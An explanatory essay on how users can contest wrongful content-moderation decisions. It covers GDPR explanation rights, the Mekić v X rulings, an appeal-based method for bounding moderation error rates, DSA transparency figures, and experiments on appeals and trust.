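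People need to know what a decision was based on to contest it, so Article 15 of the GDPR lets them ask for their data and for meaningful information about how an automated decision was made. *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš, 2025) reports that the EU Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025) that this is a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain how it reached the particular decision in terms a layperson can understand, but it does not have to hand over a mathematical formula.

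Irion and colleagues, who wrote their opinion unpaid for a lawsuit against X, conclude that a platform cannot merely tell users that their account broke the rules somewhere, at some time, for some reason. Such a notice leaves users nothing to dispute. By this reasoning, Natalia's notice would be inadequate if sent to a European user after an automated ban.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not assign the burden of persuasion. But the GDPR also requires companies to be able to demonstrate that the personal data they hold are accurate, and a false record of child sexual exploitation is very damaging. A banned user could therefore argue that the platform must prove the accusation or delete it.

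A court in Ghent has applied Article 22 to Meta, according to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law. The case concerned a shadowban, in which a platform makes a user's posts harder to find without saying so. The judges found that Meta had violated the right to contest the decision, failed to meet its duty to disclose automated decision-making, and breached good faith. Meta told users when they broke a rule but not what would follow. It also restricted personal accounts but not paid advertising accounts, which gave the impression that it imposed only penalties that cost it nothing. The court said its ruling does not automatically apply to other breaches of Facebook's rules.

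### Mekić v X

The best-documented case began with a post about child abuse policy. Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and PhD student (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*), had a paid account on X, formerly Twitter. On 11 October 2023 he criticized a European plan to scan private chats and linked to a news article about it. His post included the Dutch word for child pornography. X's software flagged the post, and X hid his account and posts from search results.

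X did not tell him about the restriction. He found out when other users said they could not find him. After a further review, X lifted the restriction on 16 October, again without telling him. He learned which post had caused it only in January 2024, when he was already suing. A five-day shadowban is much milder than losing an account, but it rested on the same kind of suspicion, and he was equally unable to respond to it.

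Mekić sued twice without a lawyer. Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024) ruled on his GDPR rights in an order of 4 July. X argued that the decision was not automated because people had set the system's parameters. The judge replied that the test is whether a person took part in the decision to restrict the account. Human involvement requires someone with the authority to change the decision to review it and consider all the relevant information. An employee who cannot reinstate an account, or who sees only the software's verdict, would not qualify. A reviewer who has never heard from the user arguably would not either, since the user's explanation may be the most relevant information.

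The restriction also affected Mekić significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. He used the account for his work. The judge also considered what could have happened if X had linked him to child abuse and reported him to NCMEC, including a criminal complaint in the United States and being refused entry to the country. A permanent ban for child sexual exploitation would presumably meet the test more easily.

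According to the judge, X should have told Mekić about the restriction at the time, along with the next steps and possible consequences, so that he could object. The judge did not fault X for restricting the account while it investigated.

Mekić had to support his own claims about hidden records, and the results were mixed. He believed that X had reported him to NCMEC, because Elon Musk had posted that such reports were automatic. X expressly denied reporting him, and the judge found one post insufficient to prove otherwise. His claim that he was on a blacklist failed for similar reasons. But he had pictures of labels attached to accounts, so the judge did not believe X's denial that it used labels and reputation scores, and ordered X to disclose them.

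X did not dispute that it keeps Guano, a log of every action taken on an account. It cited trade secrets only in general terms, and the judge rejected that defence. A user who suspects that a record exists therefore needs some evidence of it, and a platform that admits to having the record needs a specific reason to withhold it. The judge gave X a month to comply, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day after that.

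A different judge decided the other case a day later, under a European procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000. X's terms let it withdraw paid services at any time and for any reason. Court of Amsterdam (2024) found this term unfair to consumers, so X could not rely on it. X therefore needed another justification for the restriction, but presented no facts to support one. Preventing the spread of child abuse images would have been a good reason, but Mekić's post contained none, and X could not justify the restriction on the grounds that its software had flagged the post.

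This reasoning puts the whole risk of a false alarm on the platform. X breaks its contract if the user turns out to be innocent, however reasonable its suspicion was. In this case that cost X only $1.87, the part of his subscription that Mekić claimed. If every false alarm led to large damages, platforms might hesitate to act even when a child could be in danger. A court could avoid this by accepting a reasonable suspicion as grounds for a short restriction and requiring proof of a breach for a permanent one.

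X also lost wherever it could not document its own conduct. It said it had emailed Mekić an explanation in November 2023, but the judge disregarded the email because X could not show that it had reached him. X also argued that sending individual explanations would be disproportionate, but the judge held that it had to substantiate this and could not rely on its size, since the Digital Services Act places additional duties on the largest platforms. The judge also found that X had not shown it offered an effective point of contact, and ordered it to give Mekić one or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000.

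Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, calls this the first ruling on shadowbanning and the duty to state reasons, and the first award of damages under the Act. The $1.87 award, however, was for breach of contract. The judge found that X had breached Article 17 but refused to issue a formal declaration because Mekić by then knew the reason and had claimed no harm from the breach. X therefore owed no damages for failing to give reasons, whereas withholding data protected by the GDPR could have cost it €1.46 million a year.

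### What X could keep hidden

X sent Mekić some information in August 2024, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. X blacked out large parts of the Guano log and appealed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026, two and a half years after the post, according to the *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) of the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht.

The judges read the uncensored log themselves and then considered X's reasons for withholding each part. X feared that disclosing the labels on Mekić's content, such as the one for material unsuitable for the workplace, would help people evade its systems. It could not explain why showing them to Mekić would have that effect, and a general risk was not enough. Its spam labels were few and partly out of date. The advertising system's labels showed only a level of reliability, not how the system worked. Mekić already knew much of the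 security information.

X won on two points. It could withhold employees' names, which Mekić did not want, and the exact times of automated actions, because bot operators could use those times to work out how fast X's defences react. The court considered the day of each action sufficient.

Claudia van Bruggen, the Dutch state secretary for justice, told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* (2026) that companies can successfully refuse access only in exceptional circumstances. She also said the ruling applies existing law to one case. The ruling takes effect immediately, but Mekić has to enforce it himself if X does not comply.

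The two procedures answer the six questions very differently:

| Question | Exploitation ban on Instagram | Mekić's lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act first? | The user has to appeal | Mekić had to ask for his data and then sue |
| Who must produce evidence? | Meta names a rule, and the user has to guess what to answer | X had to justify the restriction and each deletion from the log; Mekić had to support his claims about records that X denied having |
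| How sure must the decider be? | The notice gives no standard | No percentage, but a mistaken suspicion did not justify the restriction |
| What happens on silence? | The ban stands, whether the user or Meta is silent | X lost the points it did not substantiate |
| Who reviews? | Software or a Meta moderator | Judges, who could read the secret log |
| Who pays? | The user loses contacts, memories and sometimes income | X paid $1.87 and modest court costs, and Mekić spent two and a half years |

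### What a banned user could be told

The Court of Appeal's distinction between the day and the exact time suggests a rule for exploitation bans. A platform could tell the user the day and the type of item, for example "a photo you posted on 3 May". With that information, Lucia could have found the photo and proved her friend's age without Meta sending anyone an image. For a private message, the platform might have to disclose less, because even the date could identify a child who reported it.

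An outsider could then check what the platform holds back. The GDPR already allows this, since a company that fears disclosure can lodge the material with a court or regulator, which weighs both sides' interests. Abuse images need a reviewer legally permitted to see them, such as a hotline that already handles such reports. If all 36,000 people who signed the petition had a wrongful ban to contest and each case took half an hour, the work would occupy about eleven people for a year.

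An independent reviewer can see that a supposedly illegal photo shows a family on a beach, or that there is no photo at all, but cannot tell whether a young-looking woman is 17 or 21 without the user's help. The reviewer could ask the user about several photos without revealing which one the software had flagged. That would take longer, but it would let an innocent user respond while telling an offender little about what was flagged.

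It is harder for a platform to disclose whether it has reported a user to the authorities. People like Ryan would be greatly relieved to hear that it has not. But if a platform told everyone it had not reported, anyone who received no answer would know that a report existed. This is the same inference Hay and Spier describe in the case of the missing videotape, except that here the suspect draws it. A platform could avoid revealing reports this way by answering nobody until the police had had a fixed period to act, and then answering everyone whose case was not still under investigation. Innocent users would remain uncertain until then.

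These European rights would not have helped Lucia, who lives in Texas. She got her account back because a reporter asked about it.

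## What successful appeals reveal about wrongful removals

We cannot tell how many removals were wrong overall from the accounts that Meta restored after press enquiries or from the 30% of contested decisions that platforms reversed under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

Agarwal and colleagues, the Meta researchers, suggest using appeals to calculate the smallest number of removals that could have been wrong, which is easier than estimating the actual number. Their paper is theoretical, and they have not tried the method on data from Meta or any other platform.

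### The smallest possible number of mistakes

Suppose a platform removes a batch of posts and reverses some of those removals on appeal. If every reversal corrects a real mistake, the batch contained at least as many mistakes as reversals. With R for the number of reversals and F for the number of wrongful removals,

R ≤ F.

This holds no matter who appeals. If only angry people or only English speakers appeal, R will be small and the minimum will be uninformative but still true. An estimate of F, however, would be reliable only if the people who appeal resembled those who don't.

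Some reversals are not real corrections. If ε is the share that are not, then F ≥ (1 − ε) × R. The platform can compare this minimum with its error budget, the share of removals that it has said in advance it will allow to be wrong. For instance, a platform that aims for 97% precision has an error budget of 3%. If D is the number of removals in the batch and b is the budget, the platform has missed its target when

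(1 − ε) × R / D > b.

In the paper's example, a platform removes one million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals, or 4.7%. Its 3% error budget allows only 30,000 mistaken removals, so it has missed its target unless at least 17,000 of the reversals (36.2%) were themselves wrong. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even figure so that readers can judge whether a platform is likely to be wrong about more than a third of the appeals it grants.

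The check can also give an early warning, because the number of reversals can only rise. A platform that will end up with 47,000 reversals passes 30,000 after about 64% of them, while one that will end up with 150,000 passes it after 20%, long before the DSA's six-month period for complaints ends.

The same reasoning works for missed violations. Suppose a platform correctly removes one million posts, and user reports then lead it to remove another 140,000 violating posts that it had missed. Without those reports, it caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violations, or 87.7%, so it can't have met a 95% target. This holds only if the million includes every violating post that the platform removed without user reports.

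Counting successful appeals can show that a platform missed its error target, but it cannot show that the platform met it. A platform with a 3% error target and 5,000 reversals could have made 5,000 mistakes or 500,000.

### When a reversal does not admit a mistake

The check depends on several conditions:

- Every reversal concerns a removal in the batch.
- The platform counts each removal only once.
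- The second reviewer had the same evidence and applied the same policy and standard of proof as the first.
- The second reviewer was right to reverse, apart from the share ε.
- The platform set its budget before it saw the results, and meant it for this batch and not as a long-run goal.

Agarwal and colleagues expect the first condition to cause most false alarms. If a platform divides June's reversals by June's removals, some of those reversals will concern posts it removed in April. Its records may also mix successful appeals with posts that engineers restored in bulk.

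*Lenient appeals.* Suppose the platform with one million removals made 20,000 mistakes, well within its 3% budget. It restores posts on appeal whenever the reviewer has any doubt, and so reverses 47,000 removals, of which 15,000 were mistakes. The platform met its target even though it reversed more than the 30,000 removals that 3% represents. About 68% of the reversals reflect the lower standard for restoring a post, well above the break-even figure of 36.2%.

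The café owner might win her appeal by giving the reviewer new evidence that a stranger sent her the threat. The removal was wrongful because the rules allowed her post. But Agarwal and colleagues measure mistakes against the evidence the platform had when it removed the post, so they would not count her case as a mistake. That standard makes sense for testing a precision figure that comes from people who also saw only the post, but it leaves out mistakes that only a user's explanation can reveal.

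A user can win an appeal by default because the platform sent no evidence, as in most of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe decides. Nobody has judged the post in these cases, so the win can't count as the platform admitting a mistake.

Errors on appeal can also lower R. If the second reviewer misreads the policy in the same way as the software, the platform upholds its mistakes. The platform can even lower R by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any wrongful removals. A drop in reversals is therefore not evidence of improvement.

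### The burden of proof across a million removals

An invented example shows how much the burden of proof affects the number of reversals. A platform removes one million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly. One in five of the wronged users appeals, which makes 10,000 appeals. One in fifty of the 950,000 users whose posts did break the rules also appeals, which adds 19,000. In 30% of appeals, the reviewer lacks evidence needed to decide, such as the original file or the message the user was quoting. In the rest, the reviewer decides correctly 90% of the time.

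If the user loses whenever evidence is missing, the platform corrects 10,000 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 6,300 mistakes and restores 19,000 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 1,330 violations. If the platform loses instead, it also restores every post in the 30% of appeals without evidence. The table adds two variations:

| Arrangement | Mistakes corrected | Violations restored |
|---|---|---|
| User loses when evidence is missing | 6,300 | 1,330 |
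| Platform loses when evidence is missing | 9,300 | 7,030 |
| Platform loses, and so sends more: evidence is missing in only 5% of appeals | 9,050 | 2,755 |
| User loses, but twice as many people appeal | 12,600 | 2,660 |

Moving the burden of proof to the platform corrects 3,000 more wrongful removals but also restores 5,700 more violations. If nothing else changes, this is worthwhile only when a wrongful removal is more than 1.9 times as bad as a missed violation. The overturn rate rises from 26% to 56%, even though the platform's original decisions are the same.

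Putting the burden of proof on the platform works much better if it changes what the platform does. In the third row, the platform sends files it otherwise wouldn't have looked for, to avoid losing. Appeals then correct almost as many mistakes as in the second row but restore fewer than half as many violations. Europe's dispute bodies have mostly not had this effect in suspension cases, where a platform that sends nothing loses very little. A burden on the platform also can't produce evidence that only the user has.

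In the first three rows, 40,000 of the 50,000 wrongful removals are never appealed, so no choice of burden of proof on appeal can correct them. The check would also miss them. Even if the platform granted all 29,000 appeals, reversals would be 2.9% of removals, just within a 3% error budget, although the true error rate is 5%. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to define in advance when their records are too sparse to show a breach, and to report such batches as uninformative instead of clean.

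### People who do not appeal

In the example, doubling the number of appeals does more good than moving the burden of proof, though the platform has to review 29,000 more cases. People may not appeal because they don't know about the removal, as Mekić did not, or because they think a single post isn't worth the effort. YouTube uploaders disputed about one in 200 copyright claims.

Platforms and moderators sometimes discourage appeals on purpose. *AppealMod* (2023) describes a system that asks banned Reddit users for more effort before a moderator reads their appeal. The moderators wanted to see whether users had reflected on what led to the ban and knew the community's norms. Users angry about a decision tended to send more toxic messages, and the moderators worried that software would reject a genuine appeal because of its tone.

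Requiring more effort to appeal is a crude way to sort good appeals from bad ones. Suppose it halves appeals from users who broke the rules and cuts appeals from those who didn't by a quarter. In the first arrangement, the platform would then review 17,000 appeals instead of 29,000, but it would correct only 4,725 mistakes instead of 6,300.

Differences in who appeals can also make a platform look fairer to some groups than it is. Suppose it removes 100,000 posts in each of two languages and gets 5,000 wrong in each. If 40% of the wronged users appeal in one language and 5% in the other, and all of them win, the platform records 2,000 reversals in the first language and 250 in the second. Both figures are valid minimums for the number of wrongful removals, but reading them as error rates would make the platform seem eight times as error-prone in the first language. Agarwal and colleagues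 acknowledge that their method gives less protection to groups who appeal less, and say that it can't be used as evidence of fairness.

### Single posts or whole systems

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that regulators rely too much on individual appeals. Douek's *Governing Online Speech* (2021) argues that because large-scale moderation will always involve mistakes, the useful questions are what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) argues that lawmakers should look at decisions made before any post comes up for review, through oversight that is more proactive and continuous than correcting errors one by one.

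Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022) reports that a platform removed a picture of Captain America punching a Nazi because it showed a Nazi. An appeal could restore that picture, but the rule or software behind the mistake would remove the next one too. In the invented example, better software that prevented a fifth of the wrongful removals would spare 10,000 people both the removal and the appeal, which is more than the 9,300 who get their posts back under the more generous burden.

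Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, agrees that moderation is a system full of trade-offs but disputes the need to choose between focusing on systems and on individual cases. Klonick, whose own work Douek criticised, says that scholars had described platforms as complex systems for years. Klonick argues that individual decisions remain essential to such systems, and that setting the two approaches against each other could undo hard-won protections for users. Klonick also objects to Douek's proposal that a new government agency oversee the least visible parts of moderation.

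The DSA provides individual redress by giving each user reasons and an appeal, and systemic oversight by requiring the largest platforms to assess risks and undergo independent audits. Agarwal and colleagues present their check as a contribution to systemic oversight, though it uses individual appeals as its data.

Appeals also give people a remedy and give the platform facts it lacks, which oversight of the whole system can't do. Knowing that 5% of removals were wrong doesn't restore anyone's post, and only the café owner can tell the platform that someone else wrote the threat they posted. If hundreds of people explained that they had posted a threat they received, the platform would have reason to rewrite its rule or retrain its software.

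### Random audits

Because so many mistakes are never appealed, a platform has to have people label a random sample of removals to estimate its error rate, as Meta does to estimate its precision. If reviewers check 1,000 removals and find 50 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3.7% and 6.5%, clearly above a 3% limit. If they check only 100 removals in a smaller language and find five wrong, the range is roughly 2% to 11%, so the platform can't tell whether it is within the limit.

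An audit can also estimate how many people never appeal a wrongful removal. If 10 of the 50 people with wrongful removals in the sample had appealed, the estimate would be about four in five. The platform could then compare languages and kinds of post to find where people with good cases are least likely to appeal.

Labellers still lack facts that aren't in the file, such as who sent the café owner the threat. The platform could reduce this problem by asking users to explain their sampled posts before anyone labels them. This would take a few thousand messages, and it would show how many mistakes can't be detected from the post alone.

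Auditing decisions doesn't necessarily improve them. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals picked 5–10% of its draft opinions at random for a quality review. According to a study cited by Agarwal and colleagues, the review had no appreciable effect on how often the appeals court later sent cases back.

Agarwal and colleagues first built a check that compared the number of removals reversed on appeal with an audit's maximum for wrongful removals, but found that it couldn't detect poor moderation. If the audit finds that at most 6.5% of a million removals were wrong, there should be no more than 65,000 genuine reversals. When moderation gets worse and the audit measures the decline accurately, that maximum rises along with the number of reversals, so the reversals still don't exceed it. If they do exceed it, the likely cause is a faulty audit or mismatched records. An error budget works better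 because it doesn't change with the platform's performance.

The six questions show how differently appeals and audits treat the same removal:

| Question | Appeal | Random audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act first? | The user | The platform, or whoever orders the audit |
| Who must produce evidence? | The user and the platform | The platform, usually from its own file |
| How sure must the decider be? | The platform's standard, often unstated | Sure enough to label the removal right or wrong |
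| What happens on silence? | The removal stands | The removal is as likely to be checked as any other |
| Who reviews? | Software, staff or an outside body | People who label samples |
| Who pays? | The user gives time and bears the delay | The platform pays the labellers |

### The accuracy figures of 2026

The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Platforms reported these in different formats until the EU introduced a common template. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first reports to use it, which cover the second half of 2025. The template includes the accuracy, precision and recall (the share of violations that the software caught) of automatic removals, and the method behind each figure.

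Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the reports of eight platforms. These are some of the figures:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
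| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook's software can miss nearly half of all violations and still score 100% for accuracy because almost every post is harmless, and leaving a harmless post up counts as a correct decision. YouTube's three figures for user content are consistent with each other if about 1% of the items measured broke the rules. In that case, software that never removed anything would also have scored 98.9% for accuracy.

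TikTok's figures are consistent only if about 96% of the items measured were violations. But the videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 made up about 0.5% of uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2026). TikTok therefore seems to have measured its software on posts already under suspicion, while YouTube measured a much wider set, so the two accuracy figures can't be compared.

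Precision is easier to compare, but it also depends on what the platform counts. Meta reports 96% precision for Facebook in Europe and around 91% worldwide in mid-2026, or error rates of about 4% and 9%. The European figure covers a different period and only automatic removals, which may explain some of the gap, and Meta may also make fewer mistakes in Europe.

The law also requires figures for each official EU language. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

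Figures on successful appeals are often the best evidence outsiders have about decisions that no person reviewed. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically (Social Media Today, 2026). It had 3,738 human moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa et al., 2025) warns that platforms can disclose selectively when they report on themselves.

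### What outsiders would need to run the check

An outsider who tried Agarwal and colleagues' check on TikTok would get a different reversal rate depending on which total they used. Maynard's totals imply that TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints in the second half of 2025. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in that period, according to Social Media Today. But Trujillo and colleagues found 169 million actions in the EU's public database that TikTok took on its own initiative under its terms, and 259 million in TikTok's own report. The reversals are 6.4%, 4.2% and 2.8% of these totals, respectively.

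All three rates are above the 2.4% error rate that TikTok's precision figure implies, but they don't show that the figure is wrong. Some reversals may concern posts removed before July, or complaints from people whose reports TikTok had rejected. Others may have followed new evidence from the user. The precision figure also covers only automated decisions.

The mismatch is worse for YouTube and X. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions on user content on its own initiative but sent only 170,000 to the database. That is fewer than the roughly 670,000 decisions it reversed after complaints, though some of those may concern advertisements. X reported 21 million such actions and sent none. Trujillo and colleagues could not tell from the data whether the cause was mistakes, different ways of counting or different readings of the law.

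The DSA does not define accuracy either. A platform can calculate it by having people check a random sample of decisions, or as the share of decisions that users did not get overturned. In the invented example, the first method would give 95% accuracy for removals. The second would give 99.2% if the user loses when evidence is missing, and 98.4% if the platform does. With the second method, a platform would look more accurate if it made appeals harder to win, and the check would be pointless because it would compare the complaint record with itself.

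Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, tested whether Instagram's DSA data were internally consistent. They found that platforms use labels such as "automation overturn rate" and "error rate" for measures that are not equivalent, as Agarwal and colleagues note.

Even perfect data would not show whether a platform had missed its accuracy target, because the DSA requires platforms to report the accuracy they achieved but not to set a target beforehand. Meta's overview for the first half of 2026 gives its precision but no target. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish an error budget for a defined batch, the date they set that budget, and matching counts of removals, reversals and confirmed misses. They think platforms already have nearly all of this except the budget.

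A platform that has to publish a target could choose one too lax to miss. Agarwal and colleagues would require it to publish the target it uses internally and to give a public reason for any change. This still depends on the platform being honest about its internal target, which outsiders can't see but a regulator could demand.

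## Experiments on appeals, explanations and trust

A platform can learn about its mistakes by counting reversals, but the count doesn't show how people feel about losing an appeal. Someone whose post stays down might accept the decision more readily after having a say. Psychologists use the term procedural justice for the idea that people judge a decision partly by how it was made, whatever the result. If this holds for content moderation, a right to appeal or a lighter burden of proof on users could make them trust removals more, even when their posts aren't restored.

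### Appeals that could not succeed

The best-known test of whether appeals improve people's perceptions of automated moderation is *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020). This large online experiment compared several forms of appeal with no appeal at all. None of the appeal designs made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy to participants, or made participants feel more in control.

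In their written appeals, participants argued about the decision, but many also questioned the aim of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer deciding whether to restore a post can't resolve these broader objections.

Atreja, Im and colleagues point out in *AppealMod* that the scenarios in this experiment were hypothetical and nothing participants wrote could change the outcome. The experiment therefore tested the effect of having a say with no chance of winning. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite more encouraging research from 1990, in which people judged a procedure fairer when they could speak, even if they spoke too late to affect the decision. It is unclear why the results differ. People may care too little about an imaginary removal to value a hearing,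 or they may not feel heard when they fill in a company's form.

### The effect of winning

People tend to find a decision legitimate when they agree with it. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* reports a survey experiment with 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan. The experiment varied who moderated the content, whether users could contest the decision, and whether the decision matched the participant's preference. Matching the participant's preference had the most consistent effect on perceived legitimacy in both countries, while the right to contest had little effect of its own.

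Participants in the experiment found algorithmic decisions most legitimate when users could contest them and the result was the one the participant wanted. When a contestable algorithmic decision went against a participant's preference, they found it significantly less legitimate. An offer of appeal may raise hopes that a bad result then disappoints, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

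The effect of the burden of proof on trust is hard to measure because the burden also changes how many users win their appeals. Suppose users rate their trust from 1 to 5 after an appeal, and winners average 4 and losers 2 whoever carries the burden. If a quarter of users win when they carry the burden and half win when the platform does, average trust rises from 2.5 to 3, even though the burden has no effect on trust apart from changing who wins. Granting half of all appeals at random would produce the same rise.

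Comparing only the users who lose their appeals under each burden of proof doesn't isolate the burden's effect, because the groups contain different people. A lighter burden lets users with doubtful cases win, so those who still lose are mostly people who clearly broke the rules. They may be less indignant for that reason alone.

### Choosing a system before the result

Wang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by asking people to choose a procedure before there was any result. Their participants were 1,919 American job seekers, each of whom made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The researchers varied six features of each system at random, including how often it wrongly rejected qualified applicants. These are the effects on the chance that a participant chose a system:

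| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after suggestions from the AI, instead of the AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| A human decides among the applicants the AI lets through | 25.7 |
| A human reviews a rejection if the applicant asks | 15.6 |
| The applicant can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
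| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |
| The system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |

A system with a right to human review won about 58% of the time and one without it about 42%, other things being equal.

If job seekers wanted that right only to correct mistakes, it should have been worth about three times as much to them in a system that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants as in one that wrongly rejects 10%. It was worth about the same in both, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than three points. They take this as a sign that applicants value procedure partly for its own sake. But applicants may also have doubted that a review would help at an employer that makes so many mistakes, or taken the offer of review as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate suggested.

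The choices were hypothetical, and applicants spent no time on the reviews. Losing a job opportunity also matters more than losing a post. Still, the result is compatible with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding, because people can want a right of appeal when they choose a system and feel no better after appealing and losing.

### Bots, people and explanations

The job seekers valued a human decision about as much as a large cut in errors, but Reddit users seem to react fairly well to removals by bots. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events involving 9.3 million users between 2021 and 2025. The researchers used account names to sort moderators into bots, individuals and shared team accounts. They then compared how much users posted before and after a removal, and how often moderators acted against them again.

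Users counted as compliant if they neither sharply reduced their posting nor kept having posts removed. They were most likely to comply, and least likely to withdraw, after a removal by a bot. They were most likely to withdraw after a removal by a shared team account, which has neither a bot's routine manner nor a person's name.

The moderators were not assigned at random. If bots deal with more badly formatted titles and people with more insults, users would mind the bots' removals less even if people had made them. Compliance is also different from trust, since a user may keep posting because they don't care about a bot's removal. Results are less favorable to automated moderation when people are asked for their views. A Cornell researcher quoted in Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* says that, when there is doubt, people seem to question an AI more than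 a human or an unnamed moderator.

Katsaros, Kim and Tyler (2023), in *Online Content Moderation*, reviewed the research and saw no necessary conflict between algorithms and procedural justice. An automated system can let people respond, give them reasons and treat them with respect.

The wording of the reasons also matters, but no single template suits every case. According to Zhou and colleagues, earlier research found that sending users to general community guidelines made moderation seem less fair, while transparent explanations improved trust. In their own data, longer explanations and direct personal address were associated with less resistance after routine removals. After serious violations, both could backfire, and messages about the good of the community worked better. Only 33 of the 480 combinations they tried remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons,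 so any particular phrase is a guess for a platform to test.

### Asking the user for more

*AppealMod* comes closest to an experiment on the burden of proof, because the system moves some of the work of providing evidence from moderators to banned users. The researchers tested it for four months in 2022 on r/pics, a subreddit with over 29 million members. Each banned user who appealed was randomly assigned either to have their message go straight to the moderators or to first receive a form from a bot. The form asked which rule had led to the ban, what had made the user break it and what they would do differently, and had them pick acceptable comments from a set of five. Moderators saw the appeal only if the user finished the form, which took a median of just under five minutes.

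| | Direct appeal | Form first |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 438 | 442 |
| Reached a moderator | 438 | 131 |
| Received a reply | 263 | 105 |
| Granted | 48 | 42 |

The researchers conclude that the form mainly discouraged insincere and abusive users, since moderators granted roughly as many appeals with much less work. Users whose first message resembled past successful appeals were indeed more likely to finish. But the numbers are small. The success rate fell from 11.0% to 9.5%, and the data are also consistent with a fall to about half the original rate. Of the 311 people who gave up, about 259 had written nothing that the researchers' software classed as toxic.

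The form suits users who regret breaking a rule better than users who broke none, because it asks what they would do differently and an innocent user has no good answer. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 users who finished the form said they did not know why the moderators had banned them. The researchers then asked users to copy the reason from the ban notice, which helps only if the notice is accurate.

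The experiment did not survey users about whether they trusted the process. Only 24% of users who were shown the form got a reply from a moderator, against 60% of those who appealed directly, and this difference might matter for trust. If people value being heard, a heavier burden at the start gives fewer of them that experience, even if few lose their accounts because of it.

### People whose posts disappeared

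Studies of affected groups can examine real removals, not just the imaginary ones used in experiments. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, asked Arab users for posts that Facebook had deleted and collected 448, most of them about the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Ten Arab annotators judged each post. About 60% of annotators saw no breach of Facebook's rules, and 71% thought the posts needed no moderation.

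This isn't an error rate, because people chose which posts to submit and the annotators may have sympathised with them. But it shows how differently a platform and its users can read the same rules. If people who disagreed this much heard the appeals, the outcome of many could depend on the burden of proof, as it could among Reddit's moderators. Some annotators also thought a post broke the rules and still wanted it left up, a problem that no burden of proof would solve.

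Many users reacted in ways that do not appear in appeal statistics. In May 2021 activists organised a campaign of one-star reviews, and the Facebook app's rating on Google Play fell from 4.0 to 2.3 in less than a month. Others wrote Arabic without its dots, an old form of the script that the software could not read. Magdy and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 Palestinian users, in which activists were often confused about why posts had disappeared.

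The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic dialects, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, for which developers have little data to train accurate models. Speakers of these languages probably have more wrongful removals to contest, and an appeal does little for them if the reviewer can't read the language well.

In *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, Are (2025) studied activists, sex workers, sex educators and LGBTQIA+ users whose content or accounts the platforms had removed, and found loopholes in the automated appeals that leave room for discrimination. In *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) asked users to help design a better process. One of the main things users wanted was communication, especially with a human moderator.

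Professionals who work on moderation have similar complaints. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held design workshops with 33 of them, from part-time moderators to corporate vice presidents. They agreed that good moderation is consistent, attentive to context and accountable, among other things, and that companies fall short at scale. Blackwell blames chronic underinvestment and business incentives. A typical outsourced moderator judges hundreds of items a day, each in seconds, so a rule that lets users explain themselves achieves little unless someone has time to read the explanation.

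### What a person needs in order to contest a decision

A user who appeals has to know what to explain. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as giving a person information she can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They ask whether counterfactual explanations, which describe how a different input would have changed the result, do this. Their examples come from hiring, health and lending, but the reasoning also applies to moderation. A user whose post was removed might read, "If your caption had been 'A stranger sent me this', your post would have stayed up."

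Such explanations are easy to read and easy to produce, because software can change the input and record the output without anyone understanding the model. This explanation helps the café owner write her next post, which Huang and Grote call recourse, but it gives her little reason to demand the removed post back and even suggests that the mistake was hers.

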